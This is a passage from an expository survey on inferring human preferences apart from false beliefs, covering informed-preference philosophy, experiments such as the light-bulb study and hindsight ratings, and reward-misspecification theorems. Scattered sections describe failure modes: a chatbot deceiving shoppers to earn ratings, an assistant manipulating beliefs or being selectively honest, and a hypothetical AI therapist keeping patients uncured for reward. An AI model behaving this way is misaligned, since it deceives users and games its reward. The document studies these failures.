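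These objections are much less damaging to corrected preferences, which don't require full information. To correct the café agent's belief, the observer only needs to know how often A is open. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams likewise asked only that people have no false beliefs. Still, an observer faces a smaller version of the problem when the false belief is about what an experience would be like. Sobel's example is someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, but would love it. An observer can correct his belief about pineapple only by predicting how much he would enjoy it, which is harder to predict for a marriage or a career.

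### A want with no true counterpart

The café agent's belief that A is always open has an obvious replacement, the true chance of 25%. Stuart Armstrong discusses a harder case in *Being wrong in ethics*, that of a believer who longs to spend eternity in heaven praising God. Armstrong assumes that God does not exist and suggests that religious readers imagine a false god from another religion. If we set the probability of this heaven to zero, we learn that the believer can't have what she wants, but we don't learn what she would want instead.

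If she wanted to praise God only as a means to something else, such as happiness, the observer could look for other ways to achieve it. But she may want it for its own sake. Armstrong therefore splits the want into simpler parts and considers each one separately:

- Humility and the ecstatic feeling of worship don't depend on God's existence, so they stay.
- Gratitude goes if she feels it only towards God. If she is also grateful to parents and mentors, it stays, and gratitude to God was a special case of it.
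- Holiness has no clear meaning of its own in this account. Armstrong suggests splitting it further, into things such as ritual and feelings of transcendence.

She also assumes, without noticing, that she would still be herself in heaven. No living person would enjoy endless praise for long, so God would have to transform her desires. Her sense of humour, favourite films and most of her personality would no longer matter. Armstrong considers this assumption the main error in what she wants.

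Armstrong finds a milder version of the same error in his own wish for a world where people spontaneously help each other. He had assumed such a world would be as efficient as one with markets. After accounting for the lost efficiency, he still mildly wants that world, so he no longer considers the preference mistaken.

The believer's case requires much more than replacing a probability. Armstrong acknowledges that she may think of praising God as a single thing, so the parts are partly his reconstruction, and another observer might divide it differently. The whole may also seem more valuable to her than its parts combined. Armstrong would rely mainly on the parts, while allowing that she may really enjoy the experience of holiness. Her other choices could provide some evidence, such as whether she seeks out ritual that has nothing to do with God. But an observer who shares her faith would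 not correct the belief, and the two observers have no agreed source to check, as they would for a café's opening hours.

### When information changes the person

Some information can change what a person wants for its own sake. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The informed self's desire to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer now. In another of Shemmer's examples, the informed self converts to a religion, which the evidence permits but doesn't require. The convert wants his actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no good reason to.

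A corrected preference avoids these problems by keeping the present reward function. It corrects the labourer's false beliefs about mathematics without changing his tastes. But a real person may be unable to learn the facts and keep the same tastes. Someone who has to study mathematics for years to understand what it is like may come to love it. His corrected preference would then be that of a person who could never exist, and nobody could check it by teaching him the facts and watching what he chose.

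An ideal preference allows the agent's tastes to change, so it may depend on which facts he learns first and how vividly he experiences them. Which kind of preference to use depends on the question. Ron's present desire to recover is enough to determine which medicine he wants. But when the labourer decides whether to go to university, he is also deciding what he might come to love.

### Are preferences the right target?

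Some critics think satisfying preferences is the wrong goal, however well informed the preferences are. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, if followed through, imply that happiness is what ultimately matters. IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, treats preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets for AI systems.

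Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose, and that some of those values may have no common scale. If so, there may be no complete reward function to hold fixed while the beliefs change. An observer could still say that someone would prefer an option that was better by all her values, but not how she would trade one value against another. Correcting beliefs also doesn't make a preference acceptable, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

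They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. This changes what an assistant should do with a corrected preference. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he smokes only because he falsely believes it is harmless. He would prefer not to smoke if he knew the truth, but that alone doesn't mean the assistant should hide his cigarettes. A good doctor would tell Ron that medicine A works better and let him decide, rather than secretly switch his pills.

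Standards of this kind still require us to separate beliefs from preferences. The doctor has to recognise that Ron is mistaken about the medicine and doesn't simply prefer B, or she won't know what to tell him.

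## Informing people and asking them again

A doctor who wants to know which medicine Ron would choose with accurate beliefs can explain how well each one works and ask him again, without having to work out what he believed before. An observer can do the same with the café agent by telling it that A is open a quarter of the time. If the agent believes this, its next choices show its corrected preference directly.

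Informing a person and asking her again skips the hardest part of the inference, but her new choice reflects a corrected preference only if she believes the information and it changes only her beliefs.

### Light bulbs before and after

In 2010, only 28% of the American home light sockets that could hold an energy-saving compact fluorescent bulb had one, although each bulb saved about $5 a year. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) investigated whether people preferred incandescent bulbs or hadn't realised what they cost to run.

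In the experiment, each of 1,533 Americans received $10 to spend. Participants chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. One of the 30 choices, picked at random, was a real purchase. The main group read that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb. A control group read statistics irrelevant to the choice.

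The cost information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by an average of $2.30 relative to the incandescents. When both packs cost $4, about 77% of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. About 90% of the control group changed their valuation by $2 or less, so asking twice made little difference by itself.

To measure mistakes, Allcott and Taubinsky assumed that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning that it removed false beliefs and inattention and did nothing else. If v is what the bulb is really worth to someone and b is the size of her mistake, she would pay v − b before reading the information and v afterwards, so the change is b.

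They used these mistakes to calculate the best subsidy, which was about $3. People who would switch for a $1 subsidy had valued the fluorescent bulb at about $0.50 less than the incandescents. Information raised such people's valuation by $2.11, so switching would leave them $1.61 better off each. People who would switch only if the subsidy rose from $3 to $4 had valued the fluorescent bulb at $3.50 less. Information raised their valuation by $1.77, so switching would leave them $1.73 worse off each. Banning incandescents would lower welfare by $0.44 per pack sold, because some people still strongly preferred them after learning the costs.

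These calculations require the same people's choices before and after being informed. Mistakes may not show up in total sales, which don't change if equal numbers of people switch in each direction. Near the market price, the information affected sales only as much as a $0.94 price cut would have, less than half the average mistake of $2.11.

Allcott and Taubinsky also checked whether participants were simply trying to please them. Some participants also read about the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks, such as its mercury content and slow warm-up, but the information's effect on their choices was not significantly different.

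There is better reason to doubt that everyone took the information in. After prompting, 89% typed the correct saving into a quiz, but in a later survey only about 30% gave an estimate that matched what they had read. The effect on what those people would pay was 34% larger than the effect in the whole group. If everyone's mistake were larger by the same proportion, the estimated loss from a ban would fall to $0.22 per pack. (People who remember such figures may differ from others in other ways too.)

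A second experiment, in large home-improvement stores, found that giving shoppers information had no significant effect on which bulbs they bought. Shoppers may have known more to begin with, because the stores already displayed some information, in which case their original choices needed little correction. Or they may not have taken in the message in a busy store, in which case their later choices still reflected any false beliefs they had.

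### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Showing people what happened is sometimes easier than telling them in advance. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping chatbot falsely tells her that a cheap model has it. If she rates the chatbot straight away, she will probably rate it highly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome.

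They compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and U(s) is the utility the customer can expect in that state. After the conversation, she assigns s the probability b(s), while a separate simulator assigns it P(s). Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot has made her 90% sure that a television is suitable, that television's foresight value is 0.8. If the simulator correctly gives it no chance of being suitable, its hindsight value is −1.

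The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by misleading the customer. This holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, but an inaccurate simulator would replace her false belief with another one, and her rating would be wrong for a different reason.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after simulated outcomes, using a language model in place of customers. They then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a product requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

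| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings gave almost no sign that one chatbot was much worse. Asking participants again revealed the difference without requiring an estimate of what they had believed.

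However, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable television. The researchers also assigned the requirements, which let them calculate true utility, but this meant the study did not test whether hindsight helps people judge by their own wants. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

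### What a labeller should believe about the agent

People who compare clips to train an agent, often called labellers, also have beliefs about the agent. Suppose a labeller assigns a value of 1 to the time a car saves by overtaking and −100 to a crash. She compares a clip of the car safely overtaking a slow driver with one of it staying behind. If she thinks the trained car would crash once in 1,000 attempts, overtaking is worth 0.9 to her and she prefers the first clip. If she thinks it would crash once in 50, overtaking is worth −1 and she prefers the second.

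Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this belief into the model of her choice. The probability that she prefers a clip is proportional to

exp(α · Σ γᵗ · [Q_b(sₜ,aₜ) − V_b(sₜ)])

Q_b and V_b are the values of actions and states if the agent then behaves as she expects, and α sets how consistent her choices are. The regret model has the same form but assumes she expects the agent to behave perfectly.

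A labeller's most useful beliefs are about the agent's real ability, because her answers decide what that agent will attempt. If she imagines a perfect driver, she may teach a mediocre one to overtake when it can't do so safely, while underrating a good driver will make it needlessly slow.

Dandekar and colleagues define a person's ideal beliefs as those that would lead her to give the answers that train the best possible policy from a fixed set of clips. This is a theoretical standard, and they don't propose calculating it. If she could give unlimited answers without error, and the agent could learn and carry out any policy, she should assume that the agent will behave perfectly.

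They also limit how much harm a mistaken belief can do. Let J\* be the agent's return if the labeller has ideal beliefs, and let δ be her error about the value of one action in one state. The trained agent's return is then at least

J\* − δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.5, the agent loses at most 5. If it spends only 1% of its time in that state (with later steps weighted less), a refined bound reduces the maximum loss to 0.05.

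The proof assumes that each clip lasts one step, that her answers contain no noise, and that the agent learns a separate action for each state and always follows her preferences. A second version allows for noise. An extension to several errors uses only the largest, which is valid if she misjudges at most one action per state. But if she underrates the best action by 0.5 and overrates another by 0.5, the agent may choose an action that is almost 1 worse and lose nearly 10 in total, instead of the 5 implied by the largest error alone.

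Dandekar and colleagues tested the theory beyond these assumptions by simulating an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random, however well they trained it. The table shows its average return for different beliefs about how often this happened.

| Randomness the labeller assumes | Actual randomness 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
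| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Assuming a perfect agent was a mistake when the agent was very unreliable, because it learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. The accurate belief did best at 0%, 30% and 50%, though only narrowly at 30%. At 10%, wrongly assuming perfection worked better, which the simple theory would not predict.

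### Two videos of the same car

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their answers. They recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video in which the car drove well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if done badly.

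After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. The analysis used only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the car drive well did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who had seen the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

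The researchers also asked the participants who saw a video which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 rated the answers for safety concerns, and the ratings suggest that the crash video lowered people's confidence in the car. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety in general. Asking them about a different car with a known record would have helped separate the two explanations.

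In the study, a single video changed people's answers, but the researchers chose the videos to raise or lower confidence, so they didn't test whether videos can correct false beliefs. For real training, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and regularly showing them how the current agent behaves. The recordings must be representative. If a car crashes in five of 100 trips and the labeller sees only ten of the safe trips, she will have a false belief about the car's safety even though every recording is genuine.

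### A limit on growing error

An AI system that informs people can also mislead them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that such systems inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should therefore set limits on this influence. One limit concerns factual beliefs that affect a person's preferences:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

The system must not act in ways expected to make any of these beliefs less accurate. This limit does not apply to moral disagreements. The system may also reduce existing errors where the evidence is reliable.

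Kanwal and Tran support the idea with an earlier study of students who looked down on block-based coding, in which learners build programs by snapping pieces together. Northwestern University's *Why Do High Schoolers See Block-Based Coding as "Not Real"?* (2026) describes folk theories from interviews with 17 high-school students. Some thought that blocks were for little kids, or that the point of computer science was to collect programming languages. Others blamed the blocks when an activity was badly designed. The researchers say such beliefs can change when students see contrary evidence, for example that people can make professional mobile apps with blocks.

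Kanwal and Tran write that correcting these beliefs changes students' preferences. The interviews make that plausible but don't measure the change. *Starting From Scratch Again and Again*, CHI 2026 map's review of the study, quotes the researchers as saying that they tested no interventions and relied on students' memories. A before-and-after experiment, like the light bulb experiment, would be stronger evidence.

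The proposed limit also permits some manipulation. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score as one measure of error, and it uses squared differences. Suppose the café agent thinks there is a 50% chance that A is open, when the true chance is 25%. An assistant could convince it that A never opens without breaking the limit, because 0% is as far from the truth as 50%. If A is worth 4 to the agent, it would then go there 27% of the time, compared with 50% if it knew the true chance. Some other measures would rule this out by treating false certainty as a much larger error.

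Selective honesty is harder to rule out. Suppose an assistant corrected the earlier patient's belief about nausea but left her underestimating the medicine's benefit. Her beliefs would be more accurate overall, but the assistant would still lead her to the wrong choice.

Kanwal and Tran propose further limits. One caps how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a chosen baseline. Another requires that the person endorse the course of events afterwards. But she would judge it by the preferences she has then, so a system could pass this test because it had changed what she wants.

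### What else could explain the new choice

The wording of an honest question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. In the light-bulb experiment, a saving of $40 over eight years could also be described as about 10 cents a week. If people would pay less for the bulb after reading the second description, the wording accounts for part of the change in their answers.

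A change in an agent's preferences can look like a failure to believe what it was told. Suppose the café agent thinks A has a 50% chance of being open and values it at 4, so it heads there 73% of the time. An observer tells it that the true chance is 25%, and its behavior stays the same. The agent may not have believed the observer, or it may have believed the observer but come to value A at 8. The observer could ask for its estimate, which should be 50% in the first case and 25% in the second. The observer could also let the agent see that A is open and make B worth 3, as in the earlier probes. The agent's choices would then show whether it values A at 4 or 8.

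The same approach works for the other explanations.

| Why the new choice may not be a corrected preference | What an observer could look for |
| --- | --- |
| She didn't believe the information or take it in | Her estimate hasn't moved, but her choice changes once she sees the facts for herself |
| The wording swayed her | Her choice changes when someone describes the same facts differently, but her estimate doesn't |
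| Someone persuaded her with selected facts | Her choice changes again when she sees a fair sample of the evidence |
| Her wants changed | She also chooses differently where the corrected facts make no difference |

Partial trust falls between the first row and full correction, and an observer can measure it with the probes described earlier. For the last row, the observer must ask the comparison questions both before and after giving the information.

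Calculation avoids these side effects because the observer changes the beliefs in a model rather than in the person. It also works on old records, and on people whose tastes would change if they learned the facts. But the observer has to know everything else that matters to the choice. Someone who assumed that shoppers knew nothing about running costs and added the $40 saving to what they would pay for the fluorescent bulb would predict that almost everyone would choose it. But informing people raised what they would pay by only $2.30, and about a quarter of them still chose incandescents at equal prices.

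That gap doesn't prove that the calculation was wrong. Allcott and Taubinsky found that unusually many informed people valued the two packs almost equally, which would be a strange coincidence if those people had fully counted the saving. Some may have expected to break or throw away the bulb early, which would make their saving small. Others may have had a bias that the information didn't remove, such as giving too little weight to many small future payments. In a rough calculation that treated all these near-equal valuations as mistaken, banning incandescents raised welfare by $1.22 per pack instead of lowering it. Asking people how long they expected to keep the bulb would help show which explanation is right.

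## Checking whether beliefs and preferences were separated

A program that has mixed someone's beliefs into her reward function can predict her everyday choices as well as one that has kept them separate. To tell which kind they have, researchers need situations in which the two kinds would make different predictions.

### Why the two get mixed

The word "preference" covers both acts and outcomes. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them because she thinks they are healthier. Either way, her choice is recorded as a preference for vegetables. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

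The usual formula for Boltzmann choice also leaves beliefs out:

P(a|s,θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s,a;θ))

A recent example is *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which uses this formula for a person working alone and bases Q on the highest reward she could still expect to collect. The formula represents her goal as θ but has no symbol for what she thinks her actions do. A programmer who calculates Q from the true dynamics therefore treats the person as knowing them, and the program can account for any mistake she makes only by changing its estimate of θ.

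Mixing an agent's beliefs with her preferences often goes unnoticed because it doesn't make ordinary forecasts less accurate. As long as neither her beliefs nor her reward function changes, a single number for each act predicts her choices perfectly.

Many benchmarks test only such forecasts. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, noted that researchers typically tested imitation programs in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and found that the programs overfitted to it. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, still make the same complaint about popular tests such as Atari games, and offer a maze generator that never puts the same maze in both the training and test sets. *The Imitator Game* (2026) changes the scene over four levels. At one level, a robot that has watched someone fill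 a cup from a teapot has to fill one from a tap. These benchmarks check whether a program has learned a goal or only a movement. To detect a belief mixed into the goal, researchers would also have to vary what the demonstrator believed.

Learned reward functions have a similar problem. Researchers have mainly judged them by agents trained alongside them. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead used the learned functions to train new agents from scratch, and studied the failures that followed. Checking accuracy on held-out data may not reveal such failures. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of data on which a reward function can have an error that low and still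 produce a bad policy, mainly because training leads the agent into situations that were rare in the data.

### Treating means as ends

A reward function that includes even a little anticipated value can make an agent do the worst thing possible. Marklund and colleagues show this with an environment of three states, where the agent can move or stay:

- In the common state, which is worth 0, moving succeeds with only a small probability ε and takes the agent to the means.
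- The means is worth −1, and moving from there always takes the agent to the end.
- The end is worth a large amount M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The person wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy is always to move, which earns an average of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the agent's reward function r̂ is a mixture of the true reward r and the anticipated value V\*, which is how much the person can expect from a state if the agent acts well from then on:

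r̂ = (1 − κ)·r + κ·V\*

Here κ is the share of anticipated value. The table uses illustrative values of 100 for M, 0.01 for ε and 3% for κ.

| | Common state | Means | End | Average if the agent always moves | Average if it stays at the means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Anticipated value, relative to the common state | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 1.92 | 97.1 |
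| Mixture with 3% anticipated value | 0 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 |

The means has a high anticipated value because the end is only one step away. Mixing in 3% of that value turns a reward of −1 into a reward of almost 2, which the agent can collect at every step by staying. If it moved on, it would reach the end only once in about 102 steps, so it stays at the means forever. With these numbers, any share above about 2% has the same effect.

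Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the share is, if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a share of 10%, an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are enough. The problem is worse for a standard learner that sees only single steps and so learns value instead of reward. With ε at 0.01, its agent gets stuck whenever M is more than about 1.01.

The person in this example has true beliefs, so mixing beliefs with preferences does harm even when she makes no mistake. If she also wrongly believed that some other state led to the end, the agent might settle in that state instead.

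Rewarding progress is safe if the agent loses that reward when its progress is undone. Marklund and colleagues point to a 1999 method by Ng and colleagues that gives each state a score and, ignoring discounting, adds the change in score at each step to the agent's reward. An agent that stays at the means earns no bonus, because its score doesn't change.

Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists start by asking patients to delay washing for a minute, then for longer. A program that learned to value the first step for its own sake might keep asking for one-minute delays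 and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would leave and bring it no more reward.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real reward functions are exact mixtures of this kind. They expect problems wherever an agent can rarely revisit the states people value most but can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them.

### How errors about the person affect the inferred reward

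No model of a person is exact, so observers need to know how much a small error matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action the same probability as the person does, and grows as these probabilities differ more.

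The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. For any set of demonstrations, a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, be most likely to take the observed actions, and still have a reward very different from the inferred one. In one example, the action and the unknown reward parameter θ both lie between 0 and 1, and people with a higher θ prefer higher actions. One person's θ is close to 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions right next to 1. The range is so narrow that the model is almost correct about her. If her only demonstration falls inside it, the observer infers that her θ is close to 1.

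Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because her quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed action. Their encouraging result rules it out by assuming that choice probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. They also assume that the demonstrations fit one value of θ best. The average squared error in the inferred θ is then at most

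(2/c) · D

Here D is the average divergence between the person and the model, and c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to θ. If the person's only fault is that she has false internal dynamics, D is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest difference between the dynamics she believes in and those the model assumes. A better model of her beliefs therefore lowers the limit on the error about her reward.

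The limit can be too high to be useful. The grid experiments had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, so the limit multiplies Δ by 75,000. But θ was between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9.

The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three simulated grids, moves went astray 30% of the time, but the demonstrators thought this happened less often. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers gradually blended these people's actual behaviour into a model of a nearly perfect player, the model became steadily better at inferring where the players were trying to land. But an analyst who doesn't know what mistake people are making can't correct the model this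 way, and a more elaborate model based on the wrong theory may not help.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It proves that the inferred reward can be badly wrong no matter how slightly the assumed dynamics differ from those the person believes in. The paper's example is a slippery grid. Suppose a woman believes that a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these movements, and another gives −1 for the straight one and 2 for each diagonal. Under both functions, leftward movements get the same numbers with the signs reversed. She expects an average reward of 1 from a rightward step under either function, so she steps right in both cases.

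If she learned that the floor isn't slippery, she would keep stepping right under the first reward function but start stepping left under the second. Even an observer who knew exactly what she had believed couldn't tell which corrected preference was hers.

The paper also criticises how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. If every reward is tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are numerically close, but they rank all courses of action in opposite orders. However, the pessimistic theorem allows for every possible reward function, including ones that treat a straight step and a diagonal step as opposites. An observer who can rule those out may do much better, provided the true reward function isn't among them. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, only one number was unknown.

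### Options the person overlooked

An observer can also be wrong about which options someone considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Her choice is the same as if she had believed the cheaper packet wasn't there.

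Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They compared two robots, one that was right about which routes the person could have chosen and one that was wrong. The table shows how much the mistake reduced the robot's return on average. A negative number means the mistake happened to increase it.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot thought she could choose | Average loss |
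| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Only some of hers | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of hers and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of hers and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All of hers and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of hers and some others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the high average in the bottom row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7. In such a case, the person might take a long route through lava because her only alternative crosses even more lava. The robot doesn't know about that alternative and thinks she rejected shorter routes with less lava, so it concludes that she likes lava and long journeys when she actually dislikes both.

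Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst case less likely. They drew the options mostly at random, so the averages don't show how often real oversights cause this much harm.

In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a more general version of the problem, in which a person may keep track of a situation differently from the program. The program then has to learn both which situations she has in mind and how much she values them.

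### Six tests

Each of these tests looks for a sign that a method has mixed beliefs with preferences.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulate agents with known beliefs and rewards | The method recovers both, including the false beliefs | It reports true beliefs and changes the reward to compensate |
| Give two agents the same goal but different beliefs | It infers equivalent reward functions | The inferred rewards differ because the beliefs do |
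| Change the dynamics and train a new agent on the inferred reward | The new agent reaches the goal in a new way | It repeats the old means or gets stuck there |
| Give an agent new information and predict its choices | The predictions are right, including where the information makes no difference | The method predicts no change, or the wrong one |
| Measure the correlation between belief and reward in the posterior | The correlation is weak, or the method reports the competing explanations | The method gives one reward despite a strong correlation, or finds none because it fixed the belief in advance |
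| Vary the assumed belief and recalculate the corrected choice | The same option is best for every plausible belief | The best option changes |

In tests where the agent's beliefs are known, a useful baseline is an observer who assumes that the agent knows the truth. This observer's error about the agent's beliefs equals the agent's error about the world. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot that watches someone in a simulated household. The robot's estimate of the person's beliefs was substantially closer to those beliefs than the truth was. The task was made easier because the simulated person had perfect perception and recognised objects the same way the robot did.

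The method Marklund and Van Roy tried passes the second test because it recovered the same reward function from two simulated judges. A method that gave everyone the same reward function would also pass, so researchers should include agents with different goals. In the third test, researchers must change something the agent was wrong about. Otherwise, a reward function with a false belief mixed into it may still work well.

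The café observer's posterior after 15 days, split between two explanations, shows what a strong correlation looks like: −0.98 between belief and utility.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Anna, Ben and Cara are simulated cyclists who cross a river each morning by bridge or by ferry. The bridge is worth 2 to each of them, and heading for a ferry that isn't running is worth 0. The ferry really runs on half of all mornings. They use Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

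| | Anna | Ben | Cara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believed chance that the ferry is running | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Worth of a ferry crossing | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of mornings heading for the ferry | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Share after learning the true chance | 50% | 50% | 73% |

Anna and Ben have the same goal but different beliefs, while Anna and Cara make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose a researcher applies three methods to the observations from the ordinary mornings, and each method fits them perfectly.

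| Method | Inferred worth for Anna, Ben and Cara | Predicted shares after they learn the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the act of heading for the ferry a single score | 3, 1, 3 | 73%, 27%, 73% |
| Assume that they know the true chance | 6, 2, 6 | 73%, 27%, 73% |
| Use the chance each of them states | 4, 4, 6 | 50%, 50%, 73% |

Only the method that uses the cyclists' stated beliefs gives Anna and Ben the same reward and Cara a different one. When the cyclists learn the truth, the other two methods' predictions are off by 23 percentage points for both Anna and Ben. After 100 mornings, the sampling error in each share is about 5 points, so the researcher would notice errors this large. But all three methods are right about Cara, whose belief was already true, so a researcher who tested only her would not find the errors in the other two.

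The successful method depends on honest and accurate statements. Suppose Anna says only that the chance is between 60% and 90%. A ferry crossing could then be worth from 3.3 to 5 to her, and her corrected share could be from 42% to 62%. Either crossing could be better for her, so the result fails the sensitivity test. If she narrows her estimate to between 80% and 90%, her corrected share is between 42% and 47%, and the bridge is better for her throughout that range.
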